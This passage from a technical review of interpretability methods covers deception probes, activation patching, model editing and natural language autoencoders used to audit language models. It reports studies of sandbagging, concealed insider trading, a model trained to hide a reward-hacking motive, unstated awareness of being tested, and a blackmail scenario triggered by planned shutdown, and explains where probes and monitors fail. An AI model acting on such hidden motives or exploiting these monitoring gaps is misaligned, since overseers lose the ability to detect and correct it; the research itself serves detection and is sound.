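The training data consist of true statements that follow an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. The method leaves out the last five tokens of each statement. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that a shortened statement such as "The blue whale is the" could still end truthfully or falsely, so the probe can learn only from the effect of the instruction. The probe had AUROCs above 0.96 on tests that included concealed insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on an evaluation).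 It also made what Natarajan and colleagues call aggregation errors, and it sometimes flagged completely honest replies.

Aggregation can rank replies wrongly even when every token score is reasonable. Suppose a 200-token reply contains a ten-token lie, and the probe gives those ten tokens a score of 4 and the rest 0. The mean is 0.2. A second reply is honest but discusses fraud throughout, and each of its tokens gets a slightly raised score of 0.3. The mean ranks the honest reply as more deceptive, while the maximum ranks the two correctly. The maximum would fail if the honest reply contained one token with a stray score of 5.

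A 2026 replication on smaller models shows how much the pooling rule can change a conclusion about transfer. Its probes were trained on role-play dialogues, averaged over the whole reply, and tested on sandbagging. Across five Llama and Gemma models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, the AUROC was between 0.157 and 0.273, so the probes usually ranked deceptive replies below honest ones.

One possible reason was format, since the role-play data are free dialogue and the sandbagging data are structured multiple-choice answers. A follow-up experiment therefore replaced each sandbagging reply with a fixed sentence that gave the same answer. It compared probes that averaged the whole reply with probes that averaged only the last four tokens. The experimenter picked the four-token window using an 8-billion-parameter Llama, froze the procedure, and then ran it on 912 examples with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct:

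| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original reply | AUROC, fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reply | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The two changes differ by 0.400, with a 95% interval from 0.350 to 0.448. Correcting an error in how the code split some training replies changed the difference to 0.395. A researcher would conclude that a uniform format helps the probe if they averaged the whole reply, but hurts it if they averaged the last four tokens.

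The procedure was frozen, so this result is unlikely to come from picking a favourable window. But each pooling rule had its own trained probe, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of pooling in training from its effect in testing. The fixed sentence also removed the reasoning that had made a reply count as deceptive, and it always put the answer near the end. Neither rule gave a usable detector, because both AUROCs for the fixed sentence were below 0.5.

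### Training data can matter more than layer or pooling

Natarajan and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that researchers worry too much about layers and tokens. They trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the honest and dishonest instructions, the factual statements, the layer and the set of tokens over which they averaged. They then calculated how much of the variation in AUC each choice explained, and repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B:

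| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the system prompt | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens averaged | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These percentages depend on the options available for each choice. In Gemma, the layer options were 20, 25 and 31, none of them early in the network. The token sets were the first five, the first ten, all but the last five, all but the last ten, and the chat-template tokens. The training statements are short, so some of these sets contain nearly the same tokens. No option replaced the mean with a maximum or learned attention.

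The instructions, by contrast, ranged from white lies to forgery, and changing them changes which concept the probe learns, so it is unsurprising that they had the largest effect. The result is a good reason not to spend much time choosing between layers 20 and 25 for this kind of probe. It doesn't conflict with the results on long inputs, where length and pooling rules varied far more. Another 23.6% of the variation in Gemma remained unexplained, and some of this could come from combinations, such as a layer that works well only with certain instructions.

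A second objection is that probes may fail on new data for reasons other than the choice of layer. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs (2026)* tested probes on Gemma 3 models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes scored at least 0.998 on clean data, but their performance collapsed when the style of the text changed. Training on varied styles brought the average AUROC on unseen styles back to between 0.979 and 0.983. The paper attributes failed transfer between domains to geometry, not to mismatched layers. On this account, deception lies along different directions in different domains, so moving the probe to a better layer would not fix the failure.

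This is a good reason to collect more varied training data before sweeping over layers again. It is weaker evidence about pooling, which can itself change how much a shift in style affects the score.

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested lie detectors on Llama 3.3 70B while the model played characters such as a flat-earther. Two of the probes read the same end-of-turn marker, but the second was also trained on questions the model had been instructed to answer wrongly. When true and false answers followed the same character prompt, the extra training data raised AUROC from 0.885 to 0.976.

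On another test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. The first probe's AUROC was 0.105, so it had mostly learned to detect whether an answer followed instructions. The second probe scored 1.000, but this is less impressive than it looks because von Klinski and colleagues designed its training data to separate correctness from instruction-following. Choosing different tokens would not have fixed the first probe, because its training data did not separate the two.

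In the same study, von Klinski and colleagues normally chose the earliest layer with the best score on held-out training data. For two of Apollo's probes, this rule would have chosen layers 4 and 5, probably because the training examples were easy enough for even a very low layer to separate. They chose again using role-play data and got layers 22 and 36. Bajwa and Poesio found a similar plateau in the smaller Llama, where deception probes scored at least 0.996 on training data at every layer from 11 to 20. When training scores are this close to perfect, they can't show which layer will work best on other data.

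### Combining layers

Instead of choosing a layer, a probe can read several at once. Cunningham and colleagues join the activations from several layers into one long vector. For a linear probe, this amounts to adding up a separate score from each layer:

$$s_t = \sum_{\ell} v_\ell \cdot h_t^{(\ell)}$$

Because each layer has its own direction $v_\ell$, the probe can follow a concept whose direction changes with depth. A single direction applied to the average of the layers' activations could not do this, and the upper layers would dominate the average because their activations have larger norms. But joining layers adds weights, and a linear probe on all 28 layers of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B has about 100,000 of them, so it can easily fit chance patterns in a small dataset.

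Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, use a probe that combines the tokens within each layer and then combines the resulting layer summaries. They tried fixed means and maxima, a learned weight for each token and layer, and an attention network with up to 35 million parameters. On safety and sentiment benchmarks, the probes were competitive with much larger dedicated classifiers. Combining layers removes the need to pick one in advance, but the learned weights, like any probe result, don't show where the model uses the information.

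### Layers, positions and width in one tool

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) varied all three choices in natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which pair a model that describes an activation in words with a model that rebuilds the activation from the description. Their baseline read one activation at a time, from layer 24 of Qwen3-8B.

They tested whether the descriptions revealed several kinds of information:

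- **A secret word.** Each of 20 modified copies of Qwen3-8B keeps one word secret. The NLA reads the token that opens the assistant's turn, and a judge model gets three guesses.
- **A fabrication.** In tasks that are impossible to complete, Qwen invents a record or a status and does not admit it. The judge looks for signs in the description that the information is made up.
- **Facts about an author.** These are the period in which a book was written, an essayist's native language and a blogger's age. Qwen usually reported them less accurately from the text itself than from the NLA's descriptions.
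- **The influence of a hint.** The judge has to decide whether a misleading mark caused a wrong answer to an exam question.

The researchers also tested whether the NLA could name the method used to reach a mathematical answer, and whether it could name a concept they had added to the activations at layer 12.

For six of the secret words (snow, ship, moon, jump, smile and flag), the baseline named the word more often from an early-layer activation than from a layer 24 activation, even though the NLA had trained only on layer 24. An auditor who used the tool only at its intended layer would have missed some words it could reveal. The result covers six of the 20 models, so it doesn't show that secrets are generally easier to read in early layers. The added concept was also easier to read at layers 12 and 18 than at layer 24, which is less surprising because the researchers had inserted it at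 layer 12.

Bazzani and Mossing then trained an NLA on the activations from layers 8 through 35 at the chosen position. It still reconstructed only layer 24, since adding other layers to the target brought no clear benefit. This version was better than the baseline at revealing the six words and the added concept, and it roughly matched or beat the baseline on the other tests.

Next they added information from earlier positions. For a token at position $t$, an attention layer combines the layer-24 activations of all preceding tokens into a single vector:

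$$z(t) = \sum_{s<t} \alpha_s\, W_V h_{24}(s), \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{\exp(\tau\,\hat{q}\cdot\hat{k}_s)}{\sum_{u<t}\exp(\tau\,\hat{q}\cdot\hat{k}_u)}$$

Here $\hat{q}$ is the current activation scaled to length 1, and $\hat{k}_s$ is a learned transformation of the activation at $s$, also scaled to length 1. Training also sets the matrix $W_V$ and the number $\tau$, which controls how sharply the weights concentrate on a few tokens. The NLA receives $z(t)$ as a 29th input. Adding this input improved the NLA's descriptions of a book's historical period and left the other results roughly unchanged. Pooling over positions could plausibly help with historical period because the clues to it may be scattered across a passage.

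Giving the NLA 12 consecutive activations had a similar benefit but made it copy more of the text. Its descriptions repeated 11.2 consecutive tokens of the text on average, compared with 2.8 for the baseline. The rebuilding model can recover much of an activation from the nearby text alone. Given only the last 12 tokens, it explained 64% of the variance, compared with about 80% when given this NLA's descriptions. A description can therefore score well in training while adding little to what an auditor could learn from the transcript.

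The final version combined the 28 layers, the attention pooling and brief extra training that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. It beat the baseline on most tests, but not on those about the influence of hints or the age of bloggers. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may hold little information about either. Another possibility is that the training goal leaves out useful information, because mentioning a fact visible at layer 10 is rewarded only if it helps to rebuild layer 24.

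Describing every token of a long transcript is expensive, so they also tried giving the NLA an average over the last $w$ tokens:

$$\bar{h}^{(w)}_\ell(t) = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=0}^{w-1}\frac{h_\ell(t-i)}{\lVert h_\ell(t-i)\rVert}$$

Scaling each activation to length 1 is one of the remedies for attention sinks described earlier. Using windows of 64 tokens reduces the number of descriptions per transcript by a factor of 64.

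Widening the window steadily lowered the success rate for the secret word, because the NLA mentioned the word far more often at the start of the assistant's turn than anywhere else, and each extra token diluted the signal. In the fabrication test, the detection rate rose until the window became wider than the invented passage, then fell. Descriptions from anywhere in the passage were about equally likely to mention the invention, so averaging kept that shared signal while the unrelated content of individual tokens partly cancelled out. The ratio $k/\sqrt{w}$ predicts both results, with $k$ fixed at about one for the secret word and, for the fabrication, growing with $w$ until the passage ends.

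Training can reduce how much is lost by averaging. Bazzani and Mossing trained another NLA on single tokens three-quarters of the time and on windows of 4, 16, 64 or 256 tokens the rest of the time. It was better at recovering secret words and added concepts from wide windows than the one trained only on single tokens. On single tokens, the two did about equally well on most tests.

The fabrication results are noisy, and Bazzani and Mossing do not use them to rank versions of the NLA. They also centred each window on the invented value, whose location they already knew. An auditor searching an unfamiliar transcript doesn't know where a fabrication is or how long it is, and even a window of the right width can straddle its edge. Overlapping windows of several widths would reduce that risk. The auditor could also take single-token readings at places such as the start of the assistant's turn,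 where even a four-token average can weaken the signal.

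## Testing a layer and position by intervention

A probe can be perfectly accurate and still read something that the model never uses. Let $v$ be the direction that a linear probe reads at some site, and let $F(h)$ be the model's final score for an answer as a function of the activation $h$ there. A small step of size $\epsilon$ along $v$ changes the score by about

$$\epsilon\, v \cdot \nabla F(h)$$

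Training fits $v$ to separate the labelled examples without using $F$, so this product can be zero no matter how accurate the probe is. Patching measures the effect on $F$ directly.

### Scoring a swap

In the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum example from Lincroft and colleagues, the logit lens applied to the activation at "Tower" in layer 20 ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. Copying that single activation into layer 20 of the Colosseum run changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", so the lens's top word does not always predict what a patch will do.

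A patch can have a large effect without changing the top answer, which is why researchers usually compute a restoration score. Let $D$ be the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome", before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Then

$$R = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{Colosseum}}}{D_{\text{Eiffel}} - D_{\text{Colosseum}}}$$

*Behemoth* (Iofinova and Alistarh, 2026) uses a score of this form. If $D$ is −4 in the Colosseum run, 6 in the Eiffel Tower run and −1 after the patch, $R$ is 0.3, although the model still scores "Rome" higher. As with the faithfulness score in the line-break experiments, 0 means no effect and 1 means full recovery, but values can fall outside that range.

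Some studies use probabilities instead, which can change how important a site appears. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the probability of "Seattle" as the home of the Space Needle is 0.923, and it falls to 0.001 when noise obscures the name. Suppose a patch raised it to 0.03. A restoration score based on probabilities would be about 0.03, making the site look almost irrelevant, while a score based on log probabilities would be 0.5.

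### From the subject to the last token

When researchers repeat the swap at every layer and position, the position where it has an effect usually moves from the subject to the end of the prompt as depth increases. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, found this by patching single tokens in OLMo-2-13B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. They used pairs such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the" and the same text with "actor" in place of "linguist". The effective patch was at the subject in early layers and at the final token in late layers.

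The position where patching works moves from the subject to the final token because an attention head copies the subject's identity there. Patching the final token before that layer transfers no information about the subject, and patching the subject after it is too late to change what was copied.

Part of this pattern would appear in any transformer. If two prompts differ only in a one-token subject, swapping that token's input vector turns one prompt into the other, so at the input the score is exactly 1 at the subject and 0 at every other token. At the top of the network, the model predicts the next word from the final token alone, so the score is 1 at that token and 0 at the others. The experiment is informative only in the layers between, where it can show the depth at which the effect moves from the subject to the final token, how abruptly it moves, and whether it passes through another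 token, as it did through the commas in the sentiment study.

Zhang and McCoy also constructed patches without running the second prompt, by learning how an activation changes when one noun replaces another as the subject. The scores from these patches correlated with those from real patches at 0.9998 or higher. This suggests that swapping two nouns shifts the activation in a regular way, at least in sentences built from one template.

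### Causal tracing

The best-known version of this experiment is causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. They added random noise to the input vectors of the subject's tokens instead of using a second prompt, and the noise usually made the model answer incorrectly. They then restored one activation at a time to its original value and measured how much the probability of the correct answer recovered.

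Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the single activation at the subject's last token in layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring activations at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had a strong effect, as expected, since the model produces its answer there.

The effect at the subject was strongest partway up the network, partly because a name such as "Space Needle" covers several tokens, and restoring only the last one at the input leaves the others noisy. When Meng and colleagues held the MLP outputs at the last subject token at their noisy values, restoring a low layer no longer helped, while restoring a higher layer still did. They concluded that middle-layer MLPs retrieve facts about the subject and that attention then carries the result to the last token of the prompt.

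*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) found a similar pattern in a model without attention, with one site at the subject's last token and another at the end of the prompt. The outputs of Mamba's selective state-space component, which carries information between tokens, mattered only at the end, much as attention does in GPT. However, no component mattered strongly at the subject alone, so the division of labour that Meng and colleagues proposed is less clear in Mamba.

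*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) traced facts in LLaDA and Dream, which fill in masked words and have no causal mask. Any token of a name can therefore draw on the whole name, but the subject's last token was still the important one. Dream may have inherited this from Qwen2.5, whose weights it started from, but LLaDA was trained from scratch, so causal masking can't fully explain why the last token matters. The peaks were weaker and more spread out than in ordinary language models, even when Park and Jo compared facts that the models predicted with similar confidence.

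### Whether the traced layer is the best one to edit

Meng and colleagues used their tracing results to choose where to edit facts. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats one weight matrix $W$ in an MLP as a memory. It computes a vector $k$ that represents the subject at its last token, searches for an output $v$ that makes the model give the new answer, and changes $W$ as little as it can so that

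$$\hat{W} k = v$$

Editing a model can make it place the Space Needle in Paris. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing should work best at the layers with the largest tracing effects.

Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 28 layers, completed correctly. They measured an edit's success by how far it raised the probability of a chosen false answer, as a share of the greatest possible rise. At layer 6, which ROME normally edits in this model, success correlated at −0.13 with the tracing effect. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

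These percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation across the other layers for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried four editing methods on five kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The layer alone explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2%. The link was strongest when they fine-tuned the model to give the right answer despite a noisy subject, which is close to what tracing measures.

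They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, even though only some do. An edit at one layer can then override what other layers contribute. On this view, causal tracing may correctly identify where a fact enters the residual stream without identifying the best place to change it.

The objection is much stronger for layers than for positions. Hase and colleagues note that ROME works better on average at the subject's last token than at other tokens, as tracing would suggest. Park and Jo found the same in both diffusion models, where edits also worked fairly well at the subject's first token but much worse at tokens after the subject. The best layers for editing overlapped with the traced layers but didn't match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose layers by measuring how well the edits worked.

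The best layer can also depend on how one edits. Iofinova and Alistarh trained a six-block model with 31 million parameters on invented facts about 120,000 subjects. Patching pointed to the first block at the subject, and ROME worked best there. Fine-tuning any one block could change a single fact. For changing ten facts, fine-tuning the last block was among the best options for preserving the model's other knowledge, but patching largely missed that block. The model is tiny and its "facts" are strings of arbitrary tokens, but the experiment shows that a localisation result can be a good guide to where to edit with one method and a poor guide with another.

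In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested the same assumption in steering. They studied two methods meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt, such as English words with their French translations or countries with their capitals, with a single vector. A task vector is an activation copied from a prompt with examples into one without them. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of a few attention heads, chosen because patching them helped restore the right answer.

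The researchers tested up to 36 models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on 11 tasks. They searched every layer and kept the best. The table gives the share of combinations of model and task in which the vector exceeded a given fraction of the accuracy with five examples:

| Method | Over 50% | Over 75% | Over 90% | Over 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, standard settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
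| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The best layer varied widely between models and tasks, and in some models the intervention had no effect at any layer. The information was sometimes spread across many heads. For country capitals in Mistral-7B v0.3, the function vector had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, about half the heads in the model. The original site may still be right when a vector fails, because a task may need several sites at once. But a layer and set of heads found in one model are a poor default for another.

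### A rhyme planned at the line break

Reading and intervening can give different results at a single token. For example, when given the opening line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,", Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

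To test whether these features affect the rhyme, they suppressed both and added a feature for "green", one token position at a time. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break. Suppression could hardly have worked at other positions, because the two features were active only at the line break. Adding the "green" feature could have worked at other positions, so its failure to do so is better evidence that the position matters.

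In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the planning site made the line end with that word 70% of the time. The model also rewrote the middle of the line to lead up to that word. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their tool may have missed some plans, or the model may not always plan.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied the same couplet in Claude Opus 4.6, a larger and later model. At the line break, the description from their natural language autoencoder (NLA) mentioned a rabbit and a likely rhyme. They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and rebuilt an activation from each version.

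Let $h$ be the model's original activation, $\tilde{h}_{\text{edit}}$ the one rebuilt from the edited text, and $\Delta$ the difference between the two rebuilt activations. The researchers tried both of these changes at the line break:

$$\text{steering: } h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert} \qquad\quad \text{replacement: } \lVert h \rVert \frac{\tilde{h}_{\text{edit}}}{\lVert \tilde{h}_{\text{edit}} \rVert}$$

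Steering with a strength $\alpha$ of 0.5 or more eliminated "rabbit" and made "mouse" and "house" the most common endings. Steering succeeded only about half the time by the paper's count, and some lines were garbled, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacement did not change the behaviour of Opus 4.6. It consistently produced "mouse" on Haiku 3.5, where the NLA was trained at the layer in which Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning.

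Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the weaker results on Opus 4.6:

- **The plan may matter most at another layer.** The NLA for Opus 4.6 reads a layer two-thirds of the way up. Changing the line break there leaves its activations in all the lower layers as they were, so later tokens can still pick up "rabbit" through attention in those layers.
- **The plan may be spread over several tokens.** Other positions would then still carry the original rhyme.
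- **The rebuilt activation may be inaccurate.** Replacement discards everything about the original activation that the description failed to capture, whereas steering keeps the original and adds to it.

The success on Haiku 3.5 fits the explanation based on layers but doesn't confirm it, because the model changed along with the layer. The NLA for Opus 4.6 also reconstructed less of its activations than the NLAs for two Haiku models did, which fits the third explanation. Copying a real activation from a couplet about a mouse into the same site would remove the reconstruction error. If that failed too, the researchers could repeat the copying at other layers, and then at several tokens together.

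Steering could also have worked better than replacement because it changed the activation more. If the two rebuilt activations have a cosine similarity of 0.95, then after scaling to the same length they differ by only 0.32 of that length, a smaller change than steering with $\alpha = 0.5$. Strong steering can also make a word more likely without changing any plan. "Mouse" does not rhyme with "grab it", and both "mouse" and "house" appeared in the edited description. The paper acknowledges that steering might only have made such words more likely. The experiment on Opus 4.6 is therefore good evidence that the line break can influence the ending, but weaker evidence that the NLA found the plan the model normally uses.

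### What one patch can support

A successful swap at one site supports only the claim that, in this pair of prompts, the copied activation carried enough information to shift the answer by the measured amount. It does not establish that the model stores the fact there, that no other site would work as well, or that the same site matters in other prompts. Steering is even weaker evidence if it requires unnaturally strong activations. For example, Lindsey and colleagues had to set the synonym features to six times their usual activation to make Haiku 3.5 give a synonym of "small" instead of an antonym.

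A swap that leaves the answer unchanged is harder to interpret. The relevant information may be elsewhere, as Lincroft and colleagues infer, or it may be both at the patched site and at another site that preserves the old answer. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes when Haiku 3.5 named the capital of the state containing Dallas. One route went through Texas to Austin, and a shortcut skipped the Texas step. Replacing the Texas features with California ones still changed the answer to Sacramento, but a stronger shortcut could have kept the answer as Austin.

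Whether an experiment detects such a backup depends on which run it alters. Suppose two sites both carry the information needed for an answer:

| How the model uses the sites | Restore one site in a spoiled run | Spoil one site in a normal run |
|---|---|---|
| Either site is enough | The right answer returns | The right answer survives |
| It needs both | The answer stays wrong | The right answer is lost |

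Causal tracing restores activations, so it can find both sites in a redundant pair but miss sites that work only together. Deleting or spoiling activations has the opposite weakness and can miss redundant sites. A researcher who spoils one site and sees no change should therefore try restoring it before concluding that the model doesn't use it. Swapping activations between two prompts gives an intermediate result for a redundant pair, because one site carries the new information while the other still carries the old. If they contribute equally, a restoration score would be about 0.5 even if the top answer stayed the same.

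Showing where the information is, or at which layer it moves, requires a sweep over layers and positions on many prompt pairs. For an 80-layer model and a 20-token prompt, that means 1,600 patched runs per prompt pair. Testing every combination of two sites would take about 1.3 million runs. Researchers therefore often patch groups of sites, such as all the tokens of a phrase or several neighbouring layers. Hase and colleagues restored five MLP layers at a time, which makes weak effects easier to detect but can't show which of the five layers was responsible.

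One way to narrow down a group is to spoil all of it and then each half separately. If the model stops giving the right answer when you spoil the whole group but still gives it when you spoil either half alone, each half probably contains a backup for the other.

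## What audits of language models found at different layers and positions

An auditor often doesn't know which concept to look for. A probe needs labelled examples of the concept, and patching needs pairs of prompts that differ in it. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) and activation oracles need neither, which makes them attractive for audits. But someone still has to choose which layers and tokens they read, and in several audits, whether the auditor found anything depended on that choice.

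### How a natural language autoencoder describes an activation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make both halves of an NLA from copies of the model they want to study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which the activation $h$ replaces one token's input vector, and writes a description $z$. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that $h$ came from, and turns $z$ into a new activation $R(z)$. Training reduces the average squared distance between the two activations:

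$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. Because gradients cannot pass through written words, the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when its description leads to a smaller reconstruction error.

This loss doesn't require descriptions to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. To prevent this, the researchers first train both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They measure quality as the share of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always outputs the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. The first stage reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8. Because the score measures variance, a description can omit a concept that contributes little to the activation without lowering the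 score much.

Each description covers one layer and one position. For their main evaluations, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a layer two-thirds of the way up the model. A description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript at that layer takes about five million tokens. They consider longer transcripts impractical to cover in full, so an auditor has to choose sections or sample tokens.

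### False details and neighbouring tokens

To measure how often descriptions are wrong, the researchers ran the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text and had a smaller Claude model check each claim against that text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specific details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the reconstructions improved.

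Claims that also appeared in the descriptions of nearby tokens were more likely to be true, so reading several neighbouring tokens helps an auditor decide what to believe. This agreement is only partly independent confirmation, because neighbouring activations draw on much of the same text. The test also covers only claims about the text, and claims about what the model privately believes can't be checked in the same way.

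Reading neighbouring tokens can also change how an auditor interprets an accurate description. In one test, a user gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions at the answer token mentioned deception, but those at earlier tokens did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. An auditor who read only the answer token couldn't have told which explanation was right.

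The most informative token can also look like formatting. In another test, the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers found that the angle bracket closing the code's tag strongly encoded the reward. They edited the bracket's description to say that even numbers were penalised, converted the edit into a steering vector, and added the vector at that token alone. This produced odd answers more often than adding a random vector did. The bracket seems to have worked much like the summary tokens described earlier, though the behaviour was fragile and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

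### A hidden motive just below the midpoint

The clearest example of an audit whose results depended on the layer involves a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known flaw. Marks and colleagues made this one from Claude Haiku 3.5. They first trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the models that score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as favoring chocolate in recipes and disfavoring advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Its hidden motive was to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly.

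Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 audit this model. The agent could talk to the model and, depending on the experiment, use an NLA, an SAE or a search of the training data. To succeed, it had to establish that the model knew its odd habits exploited known errors in reward models, not just find the habits.

The researchers trained the NLA and the SAE on general text, without the invented documents. They applied both tools to the same layer, just before the model's midpoint, at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. They used nine test prompts, including "What is your hidden goal?" and a request for an omelette recipe. The NLA's descriptions at that marker mentioned reward-model bias, and some named the Oxford study.

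According to Anthropic's research summary *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents with an NLA found the motive 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA across the reply, and found descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias. The SAE found features for individual biases but not for the idea that connected them.

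The verbalizer started as a copy of the model organism, so its own weights contained traces of the Oxford documents, and its mentions of them could have come from those weights rather than from the activation. However, the mentions were most frequent at the assistant marker, and a verbalizer that ignored its input would not be expected to favour one position. An auditor with access to a model's weights could make the same kind of copy, so the method doesn't give the agent an unrealistic advantage.

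The choice of layer is a bigger problem. Explanations from NLAs trained two-thirds of the way up the model often mentioned specific biases but not reward models. An auditor using that depth, which the paper uses in its main evaluations, could have reported strange preferences and missed the motive behind them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose the lower layer because Lindsey and colleagues had already found a feature for reward-model bias there and none in later layers. They also already knew that such features were common at the assistant marker, although the agent could run the NLA on other tokens too.

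The agent's 12% to 15% success rate is an estimate for cases where someone already knows a good layer. An auditor of a new model doesn't know one, so the success rate could be much lower.

The NLA's benefit also depended on which training data the agent could search. When the agent could search only the pretraining data, it often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and the NLA brought no benefit. When it could search all the training data, it mostly searched the later stages of training, which did not contain those documents, and the NLA helped. The NLA never significantly increased the number of individual biases the agent found.

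### Fifty tokens and the suspicion of being tested

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. Models sometimes write down this suspicion, but they could also have it without writing it down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for unwritten suspicion in Opus 4.6 by picking 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript, excluding tool calls. A grader model read the descriptions for these tokens, and the whole transcript counted as aware if the grader judged that any description showed awareness of being evaluated.

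One test checks whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files. In 16% of the transcripts, the model counted as aware of being tested, though it never wrote that it suspected a test. The share was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and Anthropic reports less than 1% for ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

The researchers call the any-of-50 rule arbitrary. Like the maximum discussed earlier, it depends on how many tokens it covers. The same formula, $1-(1-p)^n$, gives the chance that $n$ independently drawn tokens include one with an aware description, where $p$ is the share of such tokens in the reply:

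| Share of tokens with an aware description | 10 tokens sampled | 50 tokens sampled | 200 tokens sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99% |

The same model could therefore seem to suspect a test almost never or almost always, depending on the sample size. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend comparing rates between conditions rather than treating 20% as the chance that the model believes it is in a test.

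The comparisons support the measure. Steering the model towards awareness of evaluation raised the rate on all six evaluations tested, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more realistic lowered the rate or left it the same, though several differences were within the noise. The low rate on claude.ai also shows that false alarms are rare there. Under the same assumption of independence, fewer than about one description in 5,000 could have been counted as aware.

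The cutoff between awareness and noise is less certain. Two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code were counted as showing awareness, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treated this 4% as an approximate noise floor and reported that 10 of 16 evaluations exceeded 5%. The model never wrote down any suspicion in seven of those ten. But a 95% confidence interval for two in 50 runs from about 0.5% to 14%, so evaluations only slightly above 5% may not differ from ordinary use.

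Some of the descriptions may also not show that the model believed it was being tested. One that counted as aware described the text as "Consistent with swebench task format", but a model could recognise where a problem comes from without believing that anyone is testing it now. The results on the alignment tests are harder to explain this way, because those tests have no famous format to recognise.

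The blackmail test shows a weakness of random sampling. In this scenario, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, and the researchers see whether it resorts to blackmail. This was the only evaluation where the model wrote about its suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts. The NLA measure was lower than the rate of written suspicion, so a person reading the transcripts would have found more.

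Fraser-Taliente and colleagues attribute this mainly to sampling, because the written suspicion is a small part of a reply thousands of tokens long. For example, 50 random tokens from a 5,000-token reply have about a 26% chance of including any part of a 30-token remark. A larger sample would help but may not be enough, because even the descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion did not express it. The information may have been clearer at another layer, or the descriptions may have left it out because it did little to help rebuild the activation.

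### One token or the whole prompt

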